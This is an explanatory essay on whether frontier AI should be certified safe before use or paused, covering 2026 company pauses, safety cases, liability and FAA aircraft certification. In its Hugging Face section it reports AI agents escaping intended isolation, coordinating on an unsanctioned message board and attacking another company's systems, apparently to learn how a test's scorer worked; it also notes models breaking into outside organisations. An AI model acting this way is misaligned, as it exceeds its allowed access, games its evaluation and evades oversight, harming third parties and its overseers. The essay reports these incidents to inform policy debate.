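# Proving frontier AI safe before use, compared with pausing its development

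## What it means to certify an AI model or to pause its development

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Only a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build such models. During 2026, those companies, their critics and lawmakers argued about how to restrain the work while its dangers remain poorly understood. Some wanted certification, which would require a company to satisfy a regulator before selling a model, as aircraft makers and drug companies must do with their products. Others wanted a pause, in which companies temporarily stop part of the work. The two proposals differ in what a company must do and who requires it, though people often present them as rival answers to a single question.

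### Training, internal deployment and external deployment

A company trains a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns patterns from a very large body of text and other data. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards successful attempts. Internal deployment is the use of the model inside the company that built it, for instance to write code or help with research on the next model. External deployment is its release to customers or the public. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks, which is broad enough to cover both kinds.

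A company can pause at any of these stages, and in late 2026 Anthropic paused at all of them. It postponed pretraining its next model, and according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*, it also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and suspended the public release of new ones. OpenAI's pause in August was narrower. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company's announcement of a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on models it intended to deploy.

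The choice of stage matters because a gate, a point in development that nobody may pass until a stated condition is met, controls only what comes after it. A gate at public release leaves a company free to use the same model in-house indefinitely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar point in September 2026. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead* reports him saying that the industry's earlier safety frameworks were useful in their time but mainly covered the deployment of finished models, and that OpenAI now prepares a safety argument before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to raise capability significantly.

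### Certification, safety cases and the burden of proof

Certification is a formal decision by an authorised body that a product meets set safety requirements. Nobody may use or sell the product without it. This ban distinguishes certification from testing alone, since a company can test a model thoroughly, publish the results and release the model whatever they show. Under certification, a model with bad results or no results stays off the market.

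American states had begun with milder laws, which require developers to disclose safety information but not to prove a model safe before it is used. In an essay from earlier in 2026, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained why his company had backed such laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. He thought that rules written too early risked imposing pointless duties while missing the real dangers. He preferred that developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents, and that legislators use what they learned.

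A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Typically the developer writes it, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and someone with authority decides whether to go ahead. The developer has to explain why its test results add up to an acceptable level of risk. Buhl and colleagues stress that neither the results alone nor a checklist of good practices makes a safety case. They also consider safety cases useful for both a company's own decisions and a regulator's. A board of directors can demand one from the company's engineers even if no law requires it. Certification may rest on a safety case, but the two are not the same.

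The burden of proof determines whether the developer must show that a model is safe or the regulator must show that it is dangerous. A safety case places the burden on the developer, since the reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe. Who bears the burden matters most when evidence is thin. If testers study a new model for a month and remain unsure, the company may proceed if the burden is on the regulator, but not if it is on the developer. Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with much more dangerous capabilities, so for those systems the burden of proof could decide the outcome before any test results are examined.

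### Pauses, pacing and waiting periods

A pause halts some or all training, testing or release, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability without stopping it. Amodei (2026) insisted on this difference in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take adequate time to safeguard them and align them with human values and intentions, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Altman also said in September that by "pacing" he did not mean "stopping".

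Writers use "pause" to mean different things. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but also announces that Anthropic has delayed a training run by at least six weeks. The LessWrong user StanislavKrym (2026) reposted that passage as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, describing the delay with a word Amodei had avoided. Both usages are defensible, because Anthropic paused a single run, while Amodei rejects a halt to AI development as such. It therefore helps to ask what exactly has paused. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that the company had continued to release models in recent months, including updates to its leading Mythos and Fable lines.

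A waiting period is a fixed minimum time between finishing a model and using it for a given purpose. In November 2026, Anthropic adopted a 14-day period during which its researchers may not use a new frontier model to develop later ones. UNN points out that Amodei himself recommended 60 to 90 days. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems improve their successors (in its full form, without human involvement). A waiting period requires no finding about the model, so it ends on schedule even if tests went badly or never took place.

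### What ends the restraint, and who imposes it

The debate tends to merge two questions. One is whether the restraint ends on a set date or when evidence justifies ending it. The other is whether the company imposes the restraint on itself or the law requires it. The answers can be combined in four ways, and each combination has a real or proposed example.

Anthropic chose to delay the start of pretraining by a fixed period, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. No regulator required the delay, and Amodei wrote that no safety incident had prompted it.

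OpenAI also acted voluntarily when it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, but it did so because of evidence about the model. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, and that the company spoke of balancing the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Waiting a number of weeks does not fix that kind of fault.

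A waiting period set by law has so far only been proposed. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project, suggests as a stopgap that domestic regulation bar companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research and development. The rule would restrict only that use, so a company could still sell the same model to the public.

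Under aircraft certification, an airline may not carry passengers in a new type of airliner until the aviation authority has approved the design. The ban stays in place until the manufacturer can show what the authority requires, however long it waits.

| | The company imposes it | The law imposes it |
|---|---|---|
| **A date ends it** | Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks before pretraining its next model | Westover's proposed six-month lag before companies may use a new model for AI research |
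| **Evidence ends it** | OpenAI's withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra after safety concerns | Aircraft certification |

Real cases do not always fit neatly into one of the table's four cells. Anthropic's six weeks are a minimum, and the company said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January. The delay therefore also depends on evidence, which Anthropic itself judges. I would still class it by its date, though some readers may object, because the company announced a length of time but not what result would be enough.

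The distinction between voluntary and compulsory restraint is also unclear. Several companies might agree to slow down, binding themselves to one another although no law requires it. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that American courts could treat such a pact as an agreement between competitors to restrict output, which antitrust law may forbid outright even if the motive is safety. A restraint can also be voluntary when the government is involved. Scripps News described the agreement that Anthropic and other companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 as a commitment to police themselves.

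### Why "certification against voluntary pauses" misleads

Certification is in the bottom right of the table and voluntary pauses are in the top left, so they differ on both questions. An argument that seems to favour one over the other may concern only one of those differences.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public while it called for a slowdown. This is an objection to voluntary restraint. It applies as much to a company that withholds a model after bad tests as to one that waits six weeks, because either company can change its mind. A waiting period required by law would meet the objection without anyone having to prove a model safe.

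Westover criticises safety-case-based pacing, in which a company must halt development if outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. He expects auditors to fall back on unprincipled judgement, under heavy pressure to let the work continue, and companies to carry on dangerously with the auditors' approval. His objection concerns the evidence, so if he is right, making safety cases compulsory by law would not solve the problem. His remedy would still be compulsory but would not depend on safety cases.

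Some people in this debate support both certification and voluntary restraint. Amodei announced the best-known voluntary delay of the year, yet thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says that companies should set standards while legislation is being developed, because laws take time and AI advances quickly. On that view, a voluntary pause is a stopgap until binding rules are in place, and it would be a mistake to choose between the two.

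### The Hugging Face incident and the calls to slow down

The argument became pressing in July 2026, when AI agents, copies of a model that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations. The fullest outside count comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days in all. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack, apparently to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. These figures are estimates, because the investigators had to delegate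 much of their reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and some of the activity was missing from their data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the company's models compromised both its own research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems.

Other companies reported similar but smaller incidents. KTVU lists disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google between late July and mid-September that their models had broken into outside organisations during tests. On 12 September Amodei published his call to pace the frontier, and Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, endorsed it the same day. Amodei's reasons were the Hugging Face incident and the speed at which AI had begun to help build its successors. He granted that nobody had been hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he feared that within six to twelve months a more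 capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet, though he gave no calculation to support this. He also wrote that proposals to pause, which date back to 2023, had made little sense at the time because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks that mattered.

According to OpenAI, the model chiefly responsible for the incident was for internal research only and was running with reduced safeguards. A law requiring certification only before sale would not have covered it. In November, Amodei asked for risk assessments that extend to the models AI companies use internally.

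## The case for requiring proof of safety before deployment

Supporters of certification accept that a useful model may go unused while its developer tries to show that it is safe. Their argument rests on the harm a disaster would do, who could discover the danger in advance, and who agreed to run the risk, so they can make it without believing that a disaster is likely.

### Why the burden would fall on the developer

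Product law mostly works after harm has occurred. If a car's brakes fail, the injured driver sues and the manufacturer pays, and that prospect makes manufacturers careful. In October 2026 a writer for Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, pointed out that liability insurance, bonds and compensation funds only work if someone can pay for the harm afterwards. Nobody could pay for the worst outcomes that AI companies warn of. A court might award damages to the survivors of an engineered pandemic, but it could not compensate the people who died, and if humans permanently lost control of AI systems there might be no court to go to. Because harm of that kind can't be put right afterwards, a rule against it has to work beforehand.

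Supporters want developers to prove their models safe, rather than have a government test every model and ban the dangerous ones, because the developer knows more about its model and can find out more easily. It chose the training data, has the model and the computers to run it on, and already employs people who can test it. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, doubted that governments could quickly build the expertise to evaluate such systems, and wanted developers to draw on their long experience with their own systems. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, repeats a point he credits to the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information they need to make good decisions. People usually raise this point against regulation, but it is also a reason to require those who have the information to provide it.

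The burden of proof also affects whether a company wants to look for dangers in its models. If the regulator must prove danger, a developer gains by skipping tests that might reveal it, because the regulator then has less evidence. Requiring the developer to prove safety means that a missing test keeps the model off the market. Bengio and colleagues add that testers can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, because a model that fails a task in one setting may manage it in a slightly different one, or after further training. Presuming models safe until proven otherwise would therefore allow the release of models whose dangers testers had missed.

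A proof requirement relies on evidence from the developer, which knows the most about the system but also has the most money at stake. Supporters generally concede this weakness and ask for an independent check on whatever the developer submits.

The remaining premise concerns consent. An airline passenger has at least chosen to fly, whereas someone who has never used a chatbot would still suffer if an AI-assisted attack took down the power grid. The Common Dreams writer notes that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its draft prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before it sells shares. Investors can read that warning and decline to invest, but everyone else bears the risk without having been part of the decision.

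Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has tried to quantify how far this departs from normal practice. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports him saying that European nuclear plants must keep their risk of failure below one in 10 million a year, while some AI companies speak of a 10–20% risk of human extinction and some of their engineers privately say 60 or 70%. He concluded that the industry was off by a factor of 10 to 50 million, but the figures don't give that result. Even 70% is only seven million times one in 10 million, and he compared a yearly rate with a risk that has no stated period. Still, a 10% risk spread over ten years is about 100,000 times the nuclear limit. The larger problem is that the AI percentages are people's guesses, while a nuclear engineer can at least calculate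 risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves.

Supporters of requiring proof argue that when the evidence on a model's safety is inconclusive, the company should wait and lose revenue rather than expose the public to the risk. Their reasons are that the company chose to build the model, expects to profit from it and is best able to remove the doubt.

### How a gate that opens on evidence rewards research

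Supporters also argue that requiring proof of safety gives developers a financial reason to fund safety research. Suppose a new model would earn $1 billion a month, and a $500 million research programme would allow its developer to demonstrate safety three months sooner. If the developer can release the model as soon as it demonstrates safety, the programme brings in $3 billion of earlier revenue, well above its cost. If the law instead imposes a six-month wait, the programme does not bring the release forward, though the company might still fund it to protect its reputation or because its staff insist.

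Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, told a US Senate forum that requiring developers to demonstrate safety would, as an important side-effect, increase research on predictable and controllable AI. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) predicts that developers would compete to produce thorough safety cases, partly to limit their liability to customers. It also suggests that they would release models in phases, which seems plausible because a company could get approval for a limited use with modest evidence and then use the experience to argue for a wider one.

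Nobody has measured this effect for AI, and it could fail if the reviewer accepts weak tests. The requirement rewards whatever satisfies the reviewer, so companies would become very good at passing those tests. The incentive also disappears if no achievable amount of research would be enough, which is roughly what Westover believes about the most capable models. A company in that position would do better to spend its money lobbying to change the law.

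### Who has argued for it, and how far each would go

The proposal predates the incidents of 2026 by several years. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) discussed licences for deploying models and licences for developing them. It said a deployment licence alone might be inadequate because thieves can steal a model before its release, and because companies often use models in-house or try them out with hired testers long before a wide launch. *Certified Safe* (2024) records Altman telling the US Senate that OpenAI supported licensing with risk assessments before deployment. Jason Matheny, chief executive of the research organisation RAND, also testified in favour, and Senators Blumenthal and Hawley made licensing part of a bipartisan framework.

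Russell's 2023 statement makes the simplest version of the case, arguing that developers should rigorously demonstrate to regulators that their systems are safe before release, because governments already require this for nuclear power, aviation and medicines. He admitted that "safe" was too vague a requirement, and proposed as a minimum that developers prove their systems will not do certain plainly unacceptable things, such as copying themselves, breaking into other computers, revealing classified information or defaming real people. Regulators would take any system that did one of these things off the market. OpenAI's agents did one of them, breaking into other computers, when they attacked Hugging Face. Russell also said that a system could meet all these conditions and still do harm.

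In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Bengio and colleagues proposed a larger role for governments. Officials would set the acceptable level of risk, employ auditors to examine each safety case, and hold developers liable if their claims later turned out false. Strict requirements would take effect automatically when models reached certain capabilities, and relax if progress slowed. For exceptionally capable systems, such as ones that could escape human control, the paper said governments should be ready to license development itself.

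Amodei adopted a version of this position in June 2026, having previously favoured disclosure laws. He changed his mind because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability he took as proof that the risks had arrived. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on 10 June that he now thought transparency laws were not enough and wanted binding rules like those for cars, aircraft and drugs. He based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. A qualified third party would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The testers could be government staff or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. They would assess the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed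 up the other three. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release or reverse it.

The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published alongside the essay, would apply the duties to developers that use more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations) to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each developer would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator with access to the unredacted version would publish a review of it.

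The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's proposal with one that OpenAI had published eight days earlier, in which the evaluator has no power to block a deployment. Anthropic's version is stricter, but it is still milder than aircraft certification, because developers would have to produce evidence about safety without having to convince anyone that the model is safe. Under the proposal's main enforcement design, a government agency could act only after one of four violations. Three concern the process, such as a missing report or an evaluator who had too little time. The fourth is a finding, by the developer or the evaluator, that the models "as deployed" pose a significant risk of catastrophe. If the evaluator studies a model properly and remains unsure, there is no violation and the model stays on sale, whereas an aviation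 authority that remained unsure would withhold the certificate.

Russell wants the stricter rule. In a September 2026 interview, NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he compares slowing down to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He would put a barrier across the road that opens only when the developer demonstrates the necessary safety properties. He read Amodei's September essay as a request for the same barrier, but that is a generous reading given what Anthropic had proposed in June.

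The Common Dreams writer argued that Congress should create a federal licence before Anthropic sold shares to the public, in an offering that might raise more than $100 billion. The licence would require independent evaluation before deployment, insurance scaled to the plausible harm, and a power to halt training that overrode any commercial contract. The timing mattered because Anthropic had reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over a decade, and about 80% of that could not be cancelled. Once pension funds held the shares, millions of households would have a stake in opposing any halt. Congress did not act in time. By 20 November, Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, was writing about Anthropic's new investors.

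### Dean Ball on scope and power

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, takes the dangers seriously but still opposes licensing. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he grants that Mythos makes a hands-off policy unlikely to work. But he struggles to imagine how one licensing body could deal with every risk of a general-purpose technology. A drug regulator knows what to check because the company seeks approval to treat a particular disease, whereas the same AI model may write software, give medical advice and help someone attack a bank. Ball also fears that both the AI industry and its opponents would put political pressure on the licensing body, and he thinks licensing would concentrate too much power over something so fundamental to the economy.

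Amodei would narrow the scope of licensing by letting the government block a model only for one of his four risks. Specialists could assess each risk, with biologists covering weapons and security experts covering hacking. This seems to me a good reply to Ball's objection as he states it, but certification would then cover much less than the word suggests. It would exclude defamation, which was on Russell's list in 2023, and most of the ordinary harm that software does.

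The worry about regulators' power is harder to answer. Anthropic lists several possible safeguards, including requiring the agency to go to court to impose a penalty and barring it from acting on its own assessment of risk. Each protects companies from arbitrary officials by making it harder for officials to refuse approval. Enough of these safeguards would put the burden of proof back on the government. Anyone designing such a law has to choose how much protection against arbitrary officials to give up for protection against unsafe AI.

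Without a licensing body, the government could still restrict AI models. Gilman recounts in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 three days after release because of the model's hacking ability, then lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later. A statute with published criteria and a right of appeal might leave officials less discretion than they had in that case.

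Ball would prefer a national transparency standard, specialised government testing for national-security risks, and a network of private organisations, including METR, to check whether companies' safety claims are true. The inspections would be much like those Anthropic proposes, but after a bad report Ball's inspectors could tell only the public and the government, and nobody could refuse the company a licence. That may well be enough for harms that money can repair.

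### Whether competition and liability would do the job

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks no new law is necessary. He told a conference in September 2026 that safety is an engineering problem, not a legal one. According to Infobae's *No necesitamos nuevas leyes ni nuevas regulaciones* (2026), he argued that people and existing laws can control AI because it is hardware and software that people built, and that market forces already discourage companies from releasing unsafe products. ETV Bharat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Safety Is "An Engineering Problem"* (2026) reports that he advised companies to move as fast as possible, but to pause if a product is not ready or they are losing control of its development. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, also rejected Amodei's call, which disappointed Russell.

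Huang's advice, like Russell's position, puts the burden of proof on a product's maker, because a company that follows the advice withholds any product it does not trust. The two disagree about who should judge whether the maker has met that burden.

Customers do punish bad products, as Huang says, and for most software this works tolerably well, but they mainly care about harm to themselves. A bank that buys an AI model wants it to keep the bank's accounts in order, and has much less reason to pay extra for a model that cannot help a stranger make a pathogen. In the Hugging Face incident there was no buyer, since the model was not for sale. Competition may make matters worse. Gilman writes that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have both said they would stop if everyone else agreed to stop, so fear of losing ground is part of what keeps them going. As for engineering,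 Russell's 2023 statement describes large models as black boxes whose internal workings are mostly impossible to understand, so people can build a model without knowing how it will behave.

The existing laws Huang relies on include liability, the duty to pay for harm one causes. In theory, liability makes companies take precautions without a regulator, because a company that must pay for all the damage it does will buy every precaution that costs less than the damage it prevents. The theory fails when the damage exceeds what the company can pay.

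Suppose a company with $200 billion in assets is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. Chernobyl cost roughly that much in today's money, according to the figure Russell gives in Gilman's interview. The company could halve the risk to 0.5% by spending $3 billion. Society should want it to, because this would reduce the expected damage by $5 billion. But the company can lose no more than its $200 billion, so its own expected loss would fall by only $1 billion, from $2 billion to $1 billion. If it cared only about money, it would release the model unchanged rather than spend $3 billion to save $1 billion.

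The gap widens as the disaster grows. Russell estimates that COVID cost $16 trillion. For a disaster that size, the same precaution would be worth $80 billion to society but still only $1 billion to the company. Limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, prevents victims from collecting the damages the company can't pay from its owners.

An AI company's high valuation doesn't ensure that it could pay for a disaster. The biggest AI companies are worth far more than $200 billion, and the Common Dreams writer cites a valuation near $2 trillion for Anthropic, which on paper would cover Chernobyl. But that value consists mostly of profits that investors expect in future, and it would collapse after a disaster, when victims would be seeking compensation. Compulsory insurance is a better safeguard, since an insurer would want to inspect the model before covering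 it. But insurers also have limited assets, and one that refuses cover until it has seen good evidence is in effect a private licensing body.

None of this counts against liability for smaller harms. Infobae mentions the faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike that grounded thousands of flights in 2024, and courts can deal with damage on that scale. Supporters of proof before deployment mostly want to keep liability too. Bengio and colleagues propose it alongside safety cases, and under Anthropic's framework a company that met every federal requirement could still be sued.

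### The cost of benefits that arrive late

While a safe and useful model waits for approval, people go without its benefits. Amodei, who expects AI to speed up medicine enormously, accepts that regulating a product can directly reduce its benefits. In the same essay, he asks drug regulators to move faster so that AI-designed treatments do not wait years for approval. Economists have tried to measure how many lives are lost to such delays. Ball also sees a strategic drawback to delay, because he thinks America can win the global AI race only if frontier models spread rapidly through the economy.

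Supporters reply that the delay would be less disruptive than it sounds. Under Anthropic's thresholds, start-ups and university laboratories would need no approval. Customers could keep using existing models, so a three-month review would only make them wait three months for the new model's improvements. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can demonstrate safety more easily when a system's abilities are limited, so harmless models should get through quickly.

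The further reply that society can recover from a delay but not from a catastrophe is only partly true, because someone who dies of a disease that a better model would have helped to cure does not recover either. The harm a review prevents therefore has to be weighed against the benefits lost to delay. Suppose the delay permanently deprives society of $4 billion in benefits. If the review halves a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, it saves $5 billion on average and is narrowly worthwhile. If the chance was only 0.1%, halving it saves $500 million on average, which is less than the delay loses. Someone who thinks that human extinction is a real possibility will put the loss from disaster far above $1 trillion, and would accept a long review even at 0.1%.

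## How aircraft are certified

Amodei and Russell both take aviation as a model for AI. An aircraft manufacturer and its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States, spend years agreeing on what would count as proof of safety, producing that proof and checking it. The central approval is the type certificate, which covers a design, and every aircraft built to that design depends on it.

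### From application to type certificate

The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides certification into seven phases, beginning with a briefing where the manufacturer introduces the aircraft. The application has to include only a three-view drawing and whatever basic data the manufacturer has, according to *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* in the eCFR, the US government's online code of federal regulations. The FAA then appoints a project manager and makes a first assessment of the risks.

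Next, the FAA fixes the certification basis, the set of rules that the design must meet. These are normally the rules in force on the day of the application, and for an airliner they hold for five years. If the project takes longer, the manufacturer must either apply again or meet the rules in force on a date no more than five years before the certificate is issued. This protects the manufacturer from repeated rule changes but prevents it from using an old application to avoid new rules indefinitely.

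When a design has features that the rule writers did not foresee, the FAA writes special conditions that must make the aircraft as safe as the existing rules would. It can also grant exemptions, or accept an unusual safety measure if the manufacturer shows that the measure works as well as the standard one.

The manufacturer then drafts a plan for each rule, listing the tests, analyses, inspections or simulations it will use to show compliance. The FAA reviews these plans and agrees with the manufacturer on the criteria for accepting the results. Because they settle the methods and criteria early, a manufacturer that fails a test can't easily argue afterwards that it was the wrong test.

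Producing the evidence is the longest part of certification, according to *Aircraft certification* by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA expects calculations, simulations and physical tests, including tests of whether the structure withstands bird strikes and metal fatigue. Its experts examine evidence more closely where the risk is higher. In the United States, the manufacturer must finish its own inspections and tests before it presents the aircraft to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and needs permission to change the aircraft in between. FAA inspectors check that the prototype matches the drawings, and then authorise the official flight tests.

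To get the certificate, the manufacturer must show that it has met every applicable rule and sign a statement saying so. Under the eCFR rules, the FAA must also find for itself that the design complies and that no feature makes it unsafe, so it can refuse an aircraft that meets every specific rule but has a dangerous feature the rules overlooked. If both conditions are met, the manufacturer is "entitled" to the certificate, and officials can't withhold it because they dislike the company. This partly addresses Ball's worry about the power of a licensing body, but only because the aviation rules are detailed enough to settle most cases.

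### Production, faults in service and grounding

A manufacturer also needs approval to build copies of the design. According to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, the agency audits the factory's quality system before granting a production certificate. The manufacturer can then get an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft it builds without proving the design safe again. European regulators also assess the company that designs the aircraft. According to EASA's *From idea to the sky*, the company must show that it has suitable procedures, skills and resources.

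The manufacturer still has duties after the aircraft enters service. If it determines that a defect has caused an engine failure, a fire or trouble controlling the aircraft, it must tell the FAA within 24 hours. The FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, which orders owners to correct an unsafe condition in their aircraft. The National Academies reported in a late-1990s review that the FAA's certification staff ranked this continuing work first among their priorities and the certification of new designs third.

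If a fault is serious enough, the regulator grounds the fleet until the manufacturer can show that it has fixed the fault. Aviation therefore already combines certification with pauses.

### One in a billion per flight hour

Many certification rules concern a single part, such as the brakes or the doors, but section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations applies to nearly all of an airliner's systems. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) sets out its current wording. To comply, engineers list what each system does, work out what would happen if it stopped or malfunctioned, and classify the result by severity. The worse the result, the rarer it has to be. The accompanying guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives approximate limits on how often results of each severity may occur.

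| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

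The rule also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophic one, so a manufacturer normally has to design the aircraft to survive the loss of any one part, even one that is extremely reliable.

The figure of one in a billion dates from the 1960s, when British regulators were certifying Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused 10% of them. From this they concluded that system faults should cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million hours. They found it impractical to check that total by analysing every possible hazard and adding up the results, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 potentially catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the total, or one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and still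 uses the same figure.

So the number rests on an accident rate, a rough estimate and a convenient assumption. If an aircraft had 300 potentially catastrophic failures, each exactly at its limit, the combined rate would be three times what the British regulators intended. The FAA defends the figures by pointing to the safety record of aircraft designed under them. It also warns that meeting the number isn't enough if experience indicates the failure can happen.

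Suppose 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years. Together they fly 75 million hours, so a failure that occurs on average once per billion flight hours has about a 7% chance of happening even once. No manufacturer could measure such a rate by flying prototypes. Engineers calculate it from the failure rates of individual parts, which they can measure, and from the ways those parts might fail together.

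### Common causes and hidden failures

Most of the difficulty is working out how parts might fail together. Suppose an aircraft has two channels that do the same job, each fails once in 100,000 hours, and the aircraft crashes only if both fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both in the same hour is 1 in 100,000 times 1 in 100,000, or 1 in 10 billion, which is a tenth of the maximum allowed under the rule.

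Now suppose that 1% of failures have a cause that disables both channels at once. Both channels would then fail together at a rate of about 1 in 10 million per hour (1% of 1 in 100,000), which is 100 times higher than the rule allows. Adding a third channel with the same weakness wouldn't help. For the design to pass, shared causes would have to account for no more than about one failure in 10,000.

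Engineers use the term "common cause" for a single event or error that can disable several systems, such as a small fire, a leaking fluid, a lost power supply or a maintenance mistake repeated on a system and its backup. The FAA expects manufacturers to look for common causes in three ways. Engineers examine each area of the aircraft for equipment that could damage its neighbours. They study outside events, such as lightning or a burst tyre, that could affect several systems. They also look for errors in design, manufacture or maintenance that would defeat a supposedly independent backup.

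A backup is also useless if it has already failed and nobody has noticed. The FAA acknowledged that its rules before 2024 did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft in which a hidden failure could combine with another to cause a catastrophe. If a hidden failure and one other would be enough, the revised rule limits the chance that the hidden one is present to 1 in 1,000. If a backup fails once in 100,000 hours, someone has to check it about every 100 hours to stay within that limit. For the pair to meet the one-in-a-billion figure, the other part must then fail no more than about once in a million hours.

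### Why software has no failure rate

These calculations suit valves and generators, which wear out or break at rates that engineers can measure. Software doesn't wear out, but a programming mistake will cause a failure whenever the conditions that expose it arise, and two channels running the same program will fail together. The FAA also accepts that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible, because nobody can list all the states it might enter.

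Aviation regulators judge software by how carefully the company developed it. The standard they recognise, DO-178C, assigns software to one of five levels according to the harm its failure could do (*Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C*). The levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. According to EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, the standard consists of objectives, activities that can achieve them, and descriptions of the evidence that would show the objectives have been met. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) calls for developers to meet every objective for their software's level and to produce records proving it.

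Level A has 71 objectives, level D has 26 and level E has none. For the more critical software, developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and trace the code back to a requirement, so that the program contains no code without a known purpose. For level A, they must also test the logic in detail. For example, if a program acts only when the wheels are down and the speed is low, the tests must show that changing either condition alone changes the outcome.

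Nobody can convert 71 completed objectives into a failure rate. Regulators accept them because careful development removes mistakes, and because software written this way has a good record in service. Aviation certification therefore already relies on evidence other than measured risk, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to certify AI. But that evidence depends on people being able to say what each part of a program is for.

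### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX passed through this process, and two of the aircraft later crashed within five months of each other. The MAX was a new version of an airliner that the FAA had first certified in 1967, so Boeing sought an amendment to the existing type certificate. Larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, and Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

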